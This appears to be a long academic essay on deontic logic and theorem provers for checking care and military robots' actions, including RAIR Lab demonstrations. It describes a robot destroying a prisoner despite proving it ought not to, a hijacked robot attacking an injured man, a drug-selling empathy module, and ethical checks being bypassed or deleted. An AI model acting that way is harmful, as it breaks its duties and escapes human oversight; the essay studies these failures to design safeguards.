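If the resident had said at 7:20 that she would take her tablet at breakfast, she would have released the robot from its obligation. The record of that obligation would have been removed, and the robot would not have had to explain anything.

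At half past seven the two commitments do not yet conflict, because the resident may still be asleep at eight. A program that cancels only when a conflict is certain would wait until eight, when she is already awake and expecting her medicine. Cancelling early leaves time to tell her.

The nurse is neither the debtor nor the creditor of the promise, so her order doesn't cancel or release it. In the table, the order creates a rival commitment, and the robot has to choose between the two. But Singh's 1999 version also names the group within which a commitment arises and allows that group to release the debtor. On that reading, if the nurse speaks for the home, her order ends the promise, the robot has broken nothing, and no rule makes it tell anyone. The resident would still be waiting for her medicine, so the order should trigger a message to her whichever reading the designer chooses.

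Apart from that exception, only the creditor can release or assign a commitment. The program must check who is speaking before it changes the record, because "you needn't bother" ends the commitment if the resident says it but not if the porter does. Assignment needs even more care. If the outcome is written as "the creditor gets the tablet", the robot will take a resident's heart medicine to her neighbour if she assigns him her claim. The home should probably allow claims to medicine to be assigned only to someone who acts for the resident.

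A designer can also count the robot's announcement that the medicine is coming as a commitment to deliver it. A robot that knows it cannot deliver would then be making a promise that it will have to break. DCEC detects this lie by comparing what the robot says with what it believes. Checking a commitment requires only the messages and the delivery log, so an outsider can do it, but this check cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

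Actions create obligations in a similar way in the situation calculus of Kalala and colleagues, but their formula for obligation includes no creditor who could end the obligation.

The six acts don't cover everything people do with promises. Under the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods, a buyer may give a late seller more time and may refuse goods that arrive early. A resident likewise gives more time when she says that nine will be fine. *Monitoring Directed Obligations with Flexible Deadlines*, by Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, builds this flexibility into directed obligations with time windows. A rule engine tracks the stage each obligation has reached and determines which responses are allowed there. In their experiments, it monitored several contract situations correctly.

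Handing over a tablet also requires the resident to accept it. *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems (2012)* finds that most formal work on contracts either regulates each party independently or gives only a limited analysis of how one party's duties affect the other. If the resident keeps her door shut, a record that covers only the robot's side of the exchange will show the failure as the robot's.

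### Has a robot reasoned this way?

No published robot seems to choose its actions by working out what it owes to whom. The nearest systems are software agents. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) combines a programming language for agents with one formal language for commitments and another for message protocols, so that programs can reason about goals and commitments together. Its demonstrations concern business transactions.

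Part of the reason may be that logicians tend to study rights and planning separately. In a paper in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Huimin Dong and others observe that logics of rights use a very weak account of action, which limits their use for planning, while most research on planning and practical reasoning disregards rights. They start to connect the two through the right to know. A patient has a right to his hospital test results so that he can choose his treatment, and his plans depend on whether the doctor does her duty. A care robot would need to reason from the doctor's side, because the resident's plans for the morning depend on what the robot owes her.

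### Do people hold a robot to its word?

People may or may not treat a robot as a party to a promise, whatever its records contain. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (2017), the philosophers John Michael and Alessandro Salice argued that designers should learn to elicit and measure people's sense of commitment to a robot. People who feel committed might be patient when the robot works badly and stay alert when a shared task gets boring.

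Marcell Székely and colleagues, including Michael, tested the second idea in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment to Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). Participants played a two-player version of the video game Snake over the internet with what they believed was a humanoid robot. Each round grew duller as it went on, and participants could end it by pressing a button. They kept playing longer when the robot appeared to have made an effort. This supports Michael and Salice's suggestion, but only indirectly, because a player might continue out of curiosity or politeness without thinking that she owes the robot anything.

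For the care home, it matters more whether people hold the robot accountable. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie misjudged the student's performance in a game and withheld a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held it morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than a vending machine.

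In two experiments, robots made actual promises to people. Sarah Sebo and colleagues (2019), in *"I Don't Believe You"*, had a robot break a promise to each of 82 participants during a competitive game. The robot then framed the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied it. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot framed the breach as a matter of integrity and denied it. In *Promises and Trust in Human–Robot Interaction* (2021), Lorenzo Cominelli and colleagues had players decide in a game whether to trust a partner with money. A promise from a humanoid robot increased trust, but only among players who perceived the robot as very similar to a human. A promise from a plain computer box did not have that effect.

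Some people respond to a robot's promises, and the robot's appearance affects how many do. The stakes in these games were much smaller than those for a resident waiting for heart tablets. The experiments also measured trust, blame and persistence, not the structure of a directed duty. To find out whether people ascribe such a duty to a robot, an experimenter would have to vary who receives the promise and then ask who can release the robot from it.

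### Can a robot owe anything?

The formulas do not settle whether a robot can really owe anything, because any name can fill the debtor's place. Hohfeld's relations are also used to specify computer systems, where "the server owes the client a reply" is a harmless way to describe a protocol. In a care home, however, a resident who hears a robot say "I promise" may take it as more than a description of a protocol.

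On Markovich's test, the robot fairly clearly has no legal duty to the resident to give her the medicine. If it did, she would have a claim that a court make the robot compensate her for a missed dose. But a robot has no money, and courts do not treat robots as parties to a case. They would look to the home, or perhaps the manufacturer, for compensation. The legal duty is therefore O[home, resident] *b*, and the robot is one means by which the home performs it.

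Moral duties are less clear, because the answer depends on what owing requires. If an agent need only keep track of claims, respond when someone waives a claim and put things right after a failure, a well-built robot could qualify. If it must understand why the resident has a complaint, or be fairly open to blame, no current care robot obviously qualifies. Kahn's participants did blame a robot, but that is evidence about how people judge robots, not about whether the blame is fair. It also suggests a risk, since a care home might let a robot take the blame for a missed dose.

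Designers have a simpler reason to record the home as the debtor. If the record is C(robot, resident, ⊤, *b*) and the robot breaks down at ten to eight, the only party with a duty to deliver the medicine can't do it. If the record is C(home, resident, ⊤, *b*), with a separate entry that the robot is to carry it out, the home is still committed after the breakdown and a nurse can take over. The same arrangement fits the robot's promises. When the robot tells the daughter that it will bring the medicine, it commits the home, as a receptionist would, and the home has to decide which promises the robot has the power to make.

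## How is a robot's action checked by proof, and how long does it take?

A program has to turn the formulas into a decision before the robot moves, regardless of whether the robot or the home owes the resident her medicine. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed using a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to do this.

### From an ethical code to a proof

People start by choosing an ethical code, which can be any collection of rules and principles. Bringsjord and colleagues took no side between ethical theories. They even let the overseers mix them, for instance with a utilitarian approach to the dose of a painkiller and a duty-based approach to mercy killing. The prover then works from three sets of formulas:

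- **The code:** the chosen rules, translated into a deontic logic.
- **General axioms:** truths about time, events, actions and agents. For example, "later than" is transitive, so if nine is later than eight and eight is later than seven, nine is later than seven.
- **Facts of the domain:** for instance, the floor plan of the hospital.

The program contains the logic's axioms and rules of inference but not its models. Under the proposal, robots must take only permissible actions and perform all relevant obligatory ones, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions. This qualification presumably excuses a robot that takes only one of two equally good routes, or that cannot help two residents who call at once.

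People should also be able to read the proofs. The slides for a 2006 talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord 2006), require all proofs to be expressible "in smooth English". Bringsjord and colleagues therefore chose natural deduction, in which a reasoner makes a supposition, works out its consequences and then discharges it. They rejected resolution, the method of many automated provers, because few non-specialists can follow its proofs. But resolution is hard to avoid in practice. The same paper recommends Vampire, a resolution prover, and ShadowProver, a later program from the same laboratory, passes its first-order reasoning to another resolution prover. A nurse who asked why the robot had refused could read the steps about obligations and beliefs, but somebody would have to translate the resolution steps in between.

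If the automated tools cannot decide the question, the robot suspends its behaviour while human overseers settle it in an interactive proof system, where they can write their own arguments and run provers and counter-model finders on parts of them. Bringsjord thought human help was necessary because "machines are such dim reasoners".

### Two robots in intensive care

The worked example takes place in a hospital in an imagined 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. The example considers two acts:

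- ***term*:** ending H1's life support without human authorisation, in order to get organs for five people on waiting lists.
- ***delay*:** delaying H2's painkiller to save the hospital money.

The four candidate codes use Horty's logic, where ⊙[*r* stit: *q*] means that robot *r* ought to see to it that *q*. The letter O in this example names a code, not the obligation operator.

| Code | What it implies |
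|---|---|
| J | ⊙[R1 stit: *term*] |
| J* | everything in J, and ⊙[R2 stit: *delay*] |
| O | ⊙[R2 stit: ¬*delay*] |
| O* | everything in O, and ⊙[R1 stit: ¬*term*] |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O is closer to common sense. In the paper's English version of J*, R1 withholds the painkiller, but the formula assigns this action to R2, and the formula's version fits the story.

The robots' acts determine the outcome, and the designers label each outcome with signs:

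| | R2 gives the painkiller on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

To the prover, these labels are just sentence letters, and only the people who read them know that +!! is the best.

Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots meet all their *stringent* obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot is obliged to see to it that it has the obligation. In symbols, ⊙[*r* stit: ⊙[*r* stit: *q*]] implies [*r* stit: *q*]. The proof for O* is then short:

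1. O* (supposition)
2. O (from 1)
3. ⊙[R2 stit: ¬*delay*] (from 2)
4. ⊙[R1 stit: ¬*term*] (from 1)
5. [R2 stit: ¬*delay*] (from 3, if the obligation is stringent)
6. [R1 stit: ¬*term*] (from 4, if the obligation is stringent)
7. +!! (from 5 and 6, by the table of outcomes)

The overseers ask the prover whether +!! can be proved from each code in turn. It returns "no" for J, O and J* and "yes" for O*, so they put O* in force.

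The three negative answers have different meanings. Under J*, the prover could derive the worst outcome, −!!, by a proof like the one above. Under J, R1 ends life support, so the best outcome cannot occur. Under O, it still can, because R1 may leave the life support on, although nothing obliges it to. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that the best result can be obtained "only if" O* is operative, but it is also possible under O. O* is the only one of the four codes that guarantees it. To distinguish dangerous codes from merely incomplete ones, overseers have to ask the prover about the bad outcomes too.

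### What the proof assumes

Lines 5 and 6 turn what the robots ought to do into what they do, first from an obligation to a stringent obligation, then from the stringent obligation to the act.

The first step is valid in Horty's logic. What a robot ought to do at a moment depends on which of its choices are undominated, not on which one it then makes. If it has an obligation, it has that obligation in every history still open, so every choice, including the undominated ones, guarantees the obligation. The robot therefore ought to see to it that it has the obligation, which makes the obligation stringent. The reverse also holds, so the logic cannot distinguish stringent obligations from ordinary ones. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrated the difference with a meeting, where someone may simply be obliged to arrive on time, or may be under the more demanding obligation to see to it that they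 are obliged to.

Assuming that the robots meet their stringent obligations therefore amounts to assuming that they do everything they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues compared the stringency of obligations to a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The comparison supports only the first step, which holds for a similar reason. If the second step were a theorem, no robot could violate an obligation, but in Horty's models a robot that ought to wait in the corridor can still go.

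In standard deontic logic (SDL), even the first step fails, because O *p* does not imply O O *p*. In one counter-model, *p* is true in the only state acceptable from the actual state, but false in the only state acceptable from that second state.

The proof therefore shows that the best outcome follows if O* is in force and both robots comply. It gives no evidence that they will comply. It evaluates a code before the robots start work, so it does not check any particular action.

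Checking an action requires a different proof, which the robot must find before it acts. Suppose R2 is about to deliver the painkiller on time. O* implies ⊙[R2 stit: ¬*delay*], and in Horty's logic a robot never has two opposite obligations, so the prover can derive ¬⊙[R2 stit: *delay*] and allow the delivery. If R1's planner proposes *term*, the prover derives R1's obligation to refrain, so R1 must not go ahead.

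This works only if every motor command passes the check. A separate scheduling program that drives the wheels directly would bypass the prover. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that control by deontic logic will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless designers build it into a robot's operating system. To prove that no command can bypass the check, designers would have to verify the software itself, and the seven lines above don't help with that.

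The proof also depends on how acts are labelled. The definition of *term* excludes authorised acts and acts with other motives, but the prover uses *term* only as a symbol, without its definition. When H1 is stronger and her doctors start to wean her off life support, R1 will turn the machine down, and some part of the system has to decide whether this counts as *term*. If it decides wrongly, the prover will either block good care or permit a killing, and the proof will be valid in both cases.

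The rule that a robot stops and asks can conflict with the code. Suppose the prover cannot settle an unrelated question, and R2 stands still while the overseers confer, so H2's painkiller is late. If *delay* covered every late delivery, R2 would violate O* by stopping. Under the paper's narrower definition, R2 complies, but H2 is still in pain. R1 can stop more safely, because the life support keeps running while R1 waits.

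### The same example in standard deontic logic

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, repeated the intensive-care example in SDL. They treated each act as a plain sentence and required the table of outcomes to hold in every ideal state. They then used a prover to check whether the code O* is consistent with permitting +!! to be false. The two are inconsistent, so +!! is true in every ideal state if O* is in force. None of the other three codes gives this result.

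Furbach and colleagues describe their query as asking whether the best outcome "will come to pass", but they proved only that it ought to. This weaker result didn't require an assumption about compliance, so it makes clearer what a code can establish by itself.

Their method translates SDL into a description logic, a kind of language for defining concepts and sorting things under them. Each state becomes an individual, and "acceptable relative to" becomes a relation between individuals. O *p* then means that every state acceptable relative to the present one is a *p*. Another axiom ensures that at least one state is acceptable relative to each state. The designer can then use existing fast reasoners for description logics.

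The same tools can test a rule book for redundancy and consistency. To test whether a rule is redundant, the designer replaces it with its negation. If the result is inconsistent, the rule already followed from the others. Furbach and colleagues ran such tests on a version of Chisholm's puzzle about a thief who ought not to steal and ought to be punished if he does. They confirmed with the prover that the most natural translation is inconsistent. A care home would want to test its rules for consistency after every change, because in SDL a robot with contradictory rules can prove that anything is permitted.

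### The tools

Athena, the interactive system in which the group encoded Horty's logic, requires the most human work. A user writes a proof much as they would write a program, and Athena accepts the theorem only if every step is valid. This suits overseers who compare ethical codes before deployment, but a robot in operation needs a prover that runs without human help.

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues suggested that readers with an ordinary first-order prover encode whole formulas as terms. Obligation becomes a function *o*, negation a function *n*, and the predicate T marks theorems, so the rule about R1 in O* becomes O* → T(*o*(R1, *n*(*term*))). In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described two ways of reducing modal reasoning to first-order logic. Treating the operators as ordinary predicates is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about the owner of the knife. Encoding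 the entire proof theory, as in the 2006 suggestion, is accurate but "can be excruciatingly slow".

ShadowProver, a program for DCEC, uses a third method, called shadowing. It replaces each formula that begins with a modal operator with a single letter, the formula's shadow, and gives the result to a first-order prover. If the prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for the modal operators, adds the formulas it derives, and runs the prover again.

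Suppose the robot is to call a nurse if it knows at 7:40 that the lift is out of order:

1. Perceives(*r*, 7:40, Out(*lift*)) (premise)
2. K(*r*, 7:40, Out(*lift*)) → *call* (premise)

The shadow of the first premise is S₁ and the shadow of the second is S₂ → *call*, so the first-order prover cannot derive *call* from them. ShadowProver then applies the rule that an agent knows what it perceives, and obtains K(*r*, 7:40, Out(*lift*)). Its shadow is S₂, so on the second attempt the prover derives *call* by modus ponens. Replacing formulas with letters also blocks the contradiction about the knife, because the first-order prover cannot swap names inside a letter.

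With a higher-order prover, a designer can define the deontic operators instead of encoding rules for them. O *p* can be an abbreviation for "*p* is true in every acceptable state", and a general-purpose prover can reason with that definition. To change from SDL to Åqvist's system E, the designer changes the definition and keeps the prover. This method requires a logic with models, so it does not work for DCEC's operators, which have none.

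Answer set programming works differently again. A program consists of rules and constraints, and a solver looks for answer sets, collections of statements that the rules support and the constraints allow. It has two negations, one for "cannot be proved" and one for "is false". Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write obligations as constraints. Their program for Chisholm's puzzle has the following form in the medicine case:

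1. Every answer set must contain *b* or ¬*b*.
2. No answer set may contain *b* without *t*.
3. No answer set may contain ¬*b* without ¬*t*.
4. ¬*b* (a fact)

The only answer set contains ¬*b* and ¬*t*, so the robot keeps quiet, and there is no contradiction. However, the first constraint, meant to express the duty to bring the medicine, requires only that the program determine whether the robot brings it. If the designer removes line 4 and lets the solver choose, it finds two answer sets, one in which the robot brings the medicine and announces it, and one in which it does neither. Gupta and colleagues count both as acceptable, and nothing in the program favours the delivery, so a planner could decide not to bring the medicine.

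A stricter constraint, which rejects every answer set without *b*, does express the duty. But once the robot has failed and the program records ¬*b*, no answer set remains. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by switching off a constraint when it is violated, so the program no longer represents the broken duty. Each rule that the robot might break also needs its own switch. The third constraint has no switch, so if the robot announces the delivery and does not make it, again no answer set remains.

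The encoding excludes nested operators. It also turns O(*p* → *q*) and *p* → O *q* into the same constraint, so it cannot express one of the distinctions that the medicine case depends on in SDL.

### Does the search always end?

A logic is decidable if some program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. With a decidable logic, a robot could run a prover and a counter-model finder side by side and be sure of an answer, given enough time. The table covers the main languages a designer might use to write the robot's rules.

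| Logic | Decidable? | How hard |
|---|---|---|
| SDL | Yes | PSPACE-complete in general, but as hard as propositional logic if no operator occurs inside another |
| Åqvist's E, F, F+(CM) and G | Yes | As hard as propositional logic |
| The 2025 logic of explicit permissions | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Horty's dominance logic | Yes | Very hard with several agents: the underlying logic of choice is already NEXPTIME-complete |
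| Defeasible deontic logic | Yes | Time proportional to the size of the rule set |
| Answer set programs without variables | Yes | Finding an answer set is NP-complete |
| DCEC | No | No general limit on the search |
| Higher-order logic | No | No general limit on the search |

SDL is harder to check than Åqvist's conditional logics because of nested formulas such as O O *p*. In SDL, each state can have its own acceptable states, which have their own in turn, so a counter-model may need many states. In Åqvist's logics, one ranking applies to the whole model. A care home's rules rarely contain nested obligations, and without them an SDL counter-model needs at most one acceptable state for each obligation it makes false.

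In first-order logic, which DCEC contains, a systematic search eventually finds any proof that exists but may go on forever if there is none. If the search reaches its time limit during the 2006 method's clearance test, the robot does not take the action. But the robot also has to find proofs of obligation to perform its obligatory actions, so if the prover is too slow, the robot does not deliver the medicine.

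### Seconds and milliseconds

Published run times for checks of this kind range from milliseconds to about 25 seconds.

| What the program did | Time |
|---|---|
| Settled the intensive-care query in SDL (Furbach and colleagues, with the prover Hyper) | 0.048 s, or 2.6 s with the translation |
| Settled the same query with the reasoner Pellet | 2.5 s |
| Found the contradiction in the thief example with Hyper | 0.03 s, or 1.7 s with the translation |
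| Simulated one trolley scenario, with or without the action (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord) | 0.6 to 1.1 s |
| Checked that the action is not forbidden and that the agent's intentions are acceptable, for both trolley scenarios together | 0.57 s |
| Checked whether the harm is a means to the good | 0.49 s for the switch, 0.055 s for the push |
| Checked one obligation of a learning agent by model checking, with 50,000 states | 21 to 25 s |
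| Reached one legal verdict for a simulated robot arm | 0.0166 s |

The last figure comes from *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), where rules in defeasible deontic logic were run through an answer set solver. The planner took 12.5 seconds per action the arm executed, about 750 times as long as one verdict.

The 60-fold difference in time between the arm's reasoner and the trolley program doesn't show their relative speed, because they did different work. The arm's reasoner applied about a dozen rules to simple facts, such as which cell of a grid a cube occupied and what colour a sign was. The trolley program reasoned from 38 or 39 formulas about times, positions and deaths, and also had to work out what would happen with and without the action. The arm's planner did this with a learned model, and the time it took is included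 in the 12.5 seconds. A fairer comparison would be between the time the arm's reasoner took to reach its verdict and the 1.1 seconds the trolley program took to check permission, intention and means for two scenarios. Even then, the logics, the questions and the computers differ.

Some of the trolley times also depend on how long the prover searches before stopping, because the conditions on prohibition and intention require that something *not* be provable. By contrast, the push failed the test on means quickly, probably because one harm used as a means is enough to fail it.

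Checks that take milliseconds each can still take too long if the planner needs many. Running the arm's reasoner separately on each of a thousand candidate actions would have taken 16.6 seconds, longer than the planning. It is faster to compute once which parts of the grid are forbidden and then check every candidate against the result.

The acceptable time depends on the job. The trolley program took 4.2 seconds to run its simulations and checks on two dilemmas, or about 2 seconds each. A care robot could easily wait 2 seconds at the medicine cabinet, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel nearly 30 metres in that time. A designer can also do some of the work in advance. In the SDL version of the intensive-care example, translation took 98% of the time, and a care home could translate its rule book overnight.

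None of these measurements shows how the time grows with the number of rules. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot's code, axioms and facts to total at most four million formulas, about 100,000 times as many as in the trolley scenarios. They argued that existing systems could already reason quickly enough over that many formulas when the domain was known beforehand, and that annual competitions showed first-order provers getting faster. But they conceded that robots would probably need mixtures of modal and deontic logics encoded in first-order logic, and that finding proofs in these would take a long time even case by case. They did not test their method on a rule book of realistic size.

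### If nobody can write the code

All of this depends on people being able to write down an ethical code. Some philosophers, many of them inspired by Aristotle, deny that any list of rules can capture what a good person sees in a situation. Moral particularists add that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another.

Suppose a resident with dementia asks the robot every morning when her husband, who died years ago, is coming. An experienced carer might tell her the truth one day and ask her how they met on another, and might be unable to state the rule behind these choices. A prover needs the rule to be stated. If the designer writes "always answer truthfully", the robot will tell her every morning that her husband is dead.

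Bringsjord and colleagues reply in part that ethicists, "from Aristotle to Kant to G.E. Moore", state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason about them with formal or informal logic. This shows that people can state many moral principles, but not that a list of them could be complete. Aristotle also fits their argument poorly, because he warned his readers not to expect exactness in ethics.

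In the other part of their reply, they do not claim that their approach works for any robot in any environment, and they consider it unfair to demand this. The approach is "impotent" if people cannot formulate a code for the robot. They strongly recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

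The reply turns the objection into a condition for using robots at all. Delivering tablets may well meet the condition, since nurses already follow written procedures for it. The conversation about the husband probably does not, but it is not a matter of life or death, so the recommendation leaves open whether a robot may have it. Intensive care is a matter of life or death, and the example's code has only two rules for it. Those rules do not settle what R1 should do if H1 wakes up and refuses further treatment, unless somebody has decided whether her refusal counts as human authorisation.

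A defender could add that defeasible deontic logic allows rules to have exceptions, and that few particularists deny that rules work in most ordinary cases. The two sides then disagree about how many cases the rules don't handle and how bad the mistakes in those cases are. A robot with a narrow job may face few of them.

The rule that a robot stops and asks covers only some of these cases, because it applies only when the prover finds no verdict. The objection concerns cases in which the code gives a wrong verdict. There, the prover finds a valid proof, and the robot acts without asking anyone. A home that takes the objection seriously would also need to let a nurse overrule a robot that has a proof.

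## What have robots running on these logics been shown to do?

Few researchers have connected a deontic prover to a robot. Much of the published work comes from Bringsjord's Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In the mid-2010s the lab presented four demonstrations, all using DCEC, the calculus with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

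| Demonstration | Where it ran | What the robot had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The akratic robot (2014) | A physical Nao | Whether harming a prisoner would go against its own judgement |
| The medical kit | Simulation | How to meet two duties with one kit |
| The hijacked robot (2015) | Simulation | Whether it was the cause of its own action |
| The silenced robots (2015) | Simulation, then three physical Naos | Whether it could still speak |

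### A robot that acts against its judgement

In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (2014), Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues argued that only persons can suffer fully from akrasia (weakness of will), but that a robot could have a purely "intellectual" version. Their example is a military robot that knows it ought not to take revenge on prisoners but does so anyway.

The demonstration used two robots, a Nao called Robert and a sparkbot, which played Robert's prisoner. Robert has orders to detain any sparkbot it meets without harming it. In the story, sparkbots once knocked Robert over and damaged it, and Robert has wanted to destroy them ever since. In the first sequence, Robert catches a sparkbot, proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, and destroys it anyway. In the second, a set of ethical reasoning layers controls Robert, and it leaves the prisoner unharmed.

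Two of the eight conditions for akrasia that Bringsjord and Giancola reprint are difficult to formalise. One is that the robot's desire overrides its belief about its duty. DCEC expresses this by stating that, when the robot acts, it intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one. The other is that the act results from the desire. DCEC expresses this as two claims about provability: the robot's premises prove that the act happens if they include the desire, and do not prove it without the desire. The second claim again requires showing that something is *not* provable, which no program can always do in DCEC.

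In the formal model, Robert's behaviour is the result of an engineering fault. Robert starts as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later add a module for managing detainees. Each module seems harmless alone, but together they can produce an attack on a prisoner that looks like revenge. A care home could create the same kind of fault by buying a medication module from one company and a companionship module from another.

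According to the RAIR Lab, which used ShadowProver for this demonstration, the robot can avoid such an attack only if it can recognise akrasia and reason about what it has not done, as in "if I had hurt this prisoner, I would have committed an akratic act". The second sequence supports only the claim that, when the relevant facts and duties are already written as formulas, a prover can identify the forbidden act and a robot can refrain from it. The first sequence supports less, because Robert's designers supplied both the desire and the faulty combination of modules. It illustrates the definition but gives no evidence about how often real software would fail in this way.

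Robert's story also ends when the medicine is not delivered, because none of the eight conditions covers what the robot ought to do next, such as reporting the damage.

### An ethical layer in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose to remedy faults like Robert's by checking all the modules together, at a level that no module can bypass, which they call the ethical substrate. It would sit between all the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors, and it would have to approve every action the robot plans. Ideally it would also certify every change to the software.

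Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to prevent two kinds of failure. The first is the addition of a harmful module. In their story, set in 2084, a health company installs an empathy module in robots that care for dying patients. One patient will leave behind a daughter with no means of support. The module finds a television drama in which a dying chemistry teacher makes and sells drugs to provide for his family, and it directs the robot to do the same. The second is the removal of a robot's ethical controls. If a military robot's controls are an ordinary program, someone who steals the robot can delete them and use the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare this to a car's speed limiter, which many owners can disable without affecting how the car drives.

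Each module would come with a description of its knowledge and lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. The module could work in any way, even by choosing at random. Checking modules one at a time misses conflicts between them, so the substrate combines all the lists with the robot's own knowledge and uses a theorem prover to test whether they yield a contradiction.

Their worked example uses standard deontic logic (SDL). In slightly shortened form, the premises are:

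1. O *care* (the empathy module: the robot ought to take care of the patient's needs)
2. *needs* ∧ ¬*legal* (the information module: the patient needs money, and the robot has no legal way to earn it)
3. *care* (the robot's own knowledge: it takes care of the patient's needs)
4. *care* ∧ *needs* → *sell* ∨ *legal* (to meet this need, the robot must sell drugs or earn money legally)
5. *sell* → *illegal* (selling drugs is illegal)
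6. F *illegal* (the robot must not do anything illegal)

Each module passes when checked alone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the theorem prover SNARK found a contradiction in the combined set.

However, these premises are consistent in SDL. Suppose that in the only acceptable state the robot looks after a patient who needs no money. Then O *care* and F *illegal* are both true, even if the patient is actually poor and the robot sells drugs. The facts imply that the robot will break a rule, but that is not a contradiction. To derive a contradiction, the prover must infer O *illegal* from O *care*, and SDL allows this only if "*care* implies *illegal*" is a theorem, not just a fact about one patient. SNARK's input must therefore have been stronger than the printed premises. A designer could legitimately strengthen the premises by writing lines 2, 4 and 5 as settled facts, with □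 in front, and using a logic in which whatever an obligation makes unavoidable is also obligatory. Somebody would then have to decide whether the patient's poverty is settled, since a social worker might be able to help.

In this example, the robot learns that a particular patient needs money only after someone has installed the empathy module, so a check at installation would find nothing wrong. The substrate therefore has to repeat the check as the robot's information changes, and each repeat adds running time.

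If the substrate finds a contradiction while someone is installing a module, it can refuse the module. It could also repair the combined rules with as few changes as possible. This is risky unless the rules are ranked, because deleting the ban on illegal acts is a single change that would remove the contradiction.

The laboratory has not built the substrate in this form. Its working design connects to DIARC, a robot control system from another university, through four layers. The first is a fast, shallow check. If it finds that a situation needs ethical reasoning, the second layer looks for a similar past case. If that is inconclusive, the third layer reasons in DCEC, and the last adds a richer form of "if … then". The control system uses these layers only when it judges a situation to be ethically charged, so it can act without a check if it fails to notice the problem. Govindarajulu and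 Bringsjord concede that this does not meet their requirement. They did not have access to medical or military robots at the operating-system level, and they expected formal verification of the substrate to be very hard because few people are trained to do it.

### Two injured soldiers and one medical kit

Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a robot that followed a very simple rule to save people. When two people were in danger at once, it sometimes dithered so long that it saved neither. In response, the RAIR Lab used PAGI World, its two-dimensional simulator, to test a robot with a duty to give medical kits to injured soldiers. There were two injured soldiers and only one kit.

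The robot's duties are written as formulas in DCEC. It infers from them that it cannot carry out both duties in the ordinary way, so it looks for another option, such as cutting the kit in half. If an option satisfies both duties well enough, the robot takes it. Otherwise it forces itself to choose one soldier.

A care robot faces the same situation when two residents in different wings both need their medicine at eight. The simulation shows that a robot can notice a conflict between duties and keep working, but the logic helps more with detecting the conflict than with resolving it. DCEC's published rules do not define when half a kit satisfies a duty "well enough", and no rule ranks the soldiers, so the designers had to supply a standard and a way to choose. They also had to make cutting the kit one of the robot's possible actions. Half a bandage roll may be useful to each soldier, but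 giving two residents half a heart tablet each could harm them both, so someone who knows what each item is for would have to set the standard.

### A hijacked robot

In the third demonstration a virus takes over a robot that has a duty to help injured comrades. Whenever the robot forms the intention to help one, the virus makes it attack him instead. In Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, the robot can give an injured man a medical kit or push him off a ledge into lava. The study ran three cases in PAGI World:

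- **Hijacked, without knowledge of ownership:** the robot attacks the man. One of its premises is that an agent who acts while knowing the effects of the act intended it. The robot sees itself attack and knows what attacks do, so it concludes that it intended to harm him. It also intended to help him, and the combination leads to absurdity.
- **Hijacked, with knowledge of ownership:** the robot also has a test for whether it caused an outcome itself. The test looks for an intention of its own, for the matching action, and for the absence of any other known cause. The attack matches none of its intentions, so the robot shuts itself down.
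- **Not hijacked:** the robot helps the man and recognises the action as its own.

Owning an obligation requires a first-person belief. Bello and colleagues explain this with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He had no reason to look in his own trolley until he realised that he was that shopper. Similarly, a care robot that knows "robot 2 ought to bring the medicine" will not set off unless it also knows that it is robot 2. DCEC marks first-person beliefs with a special symbol.

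The result depends heavily on the set-up. It assumes that all agents perceive everything that happens, which no real robot does. The robot acts on an intention only if it is not already carrying out another act, and the virus ensures that it is. Bello and colleagues therefore had to add a fail-safe that cuts the power, which protects the robot only if the virus does not interfere with it. Shutting down also leaves the injured man without help, so a hijacked care robot with this design would do no harm with the medicine but would not deliver it either. The paper only outlines its proofs, and Bello and colleagues still expected to have a machine verify them. They called their progress "relatively minor" compared with what a full account of free choice would need.

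### Which robot has been silenced?

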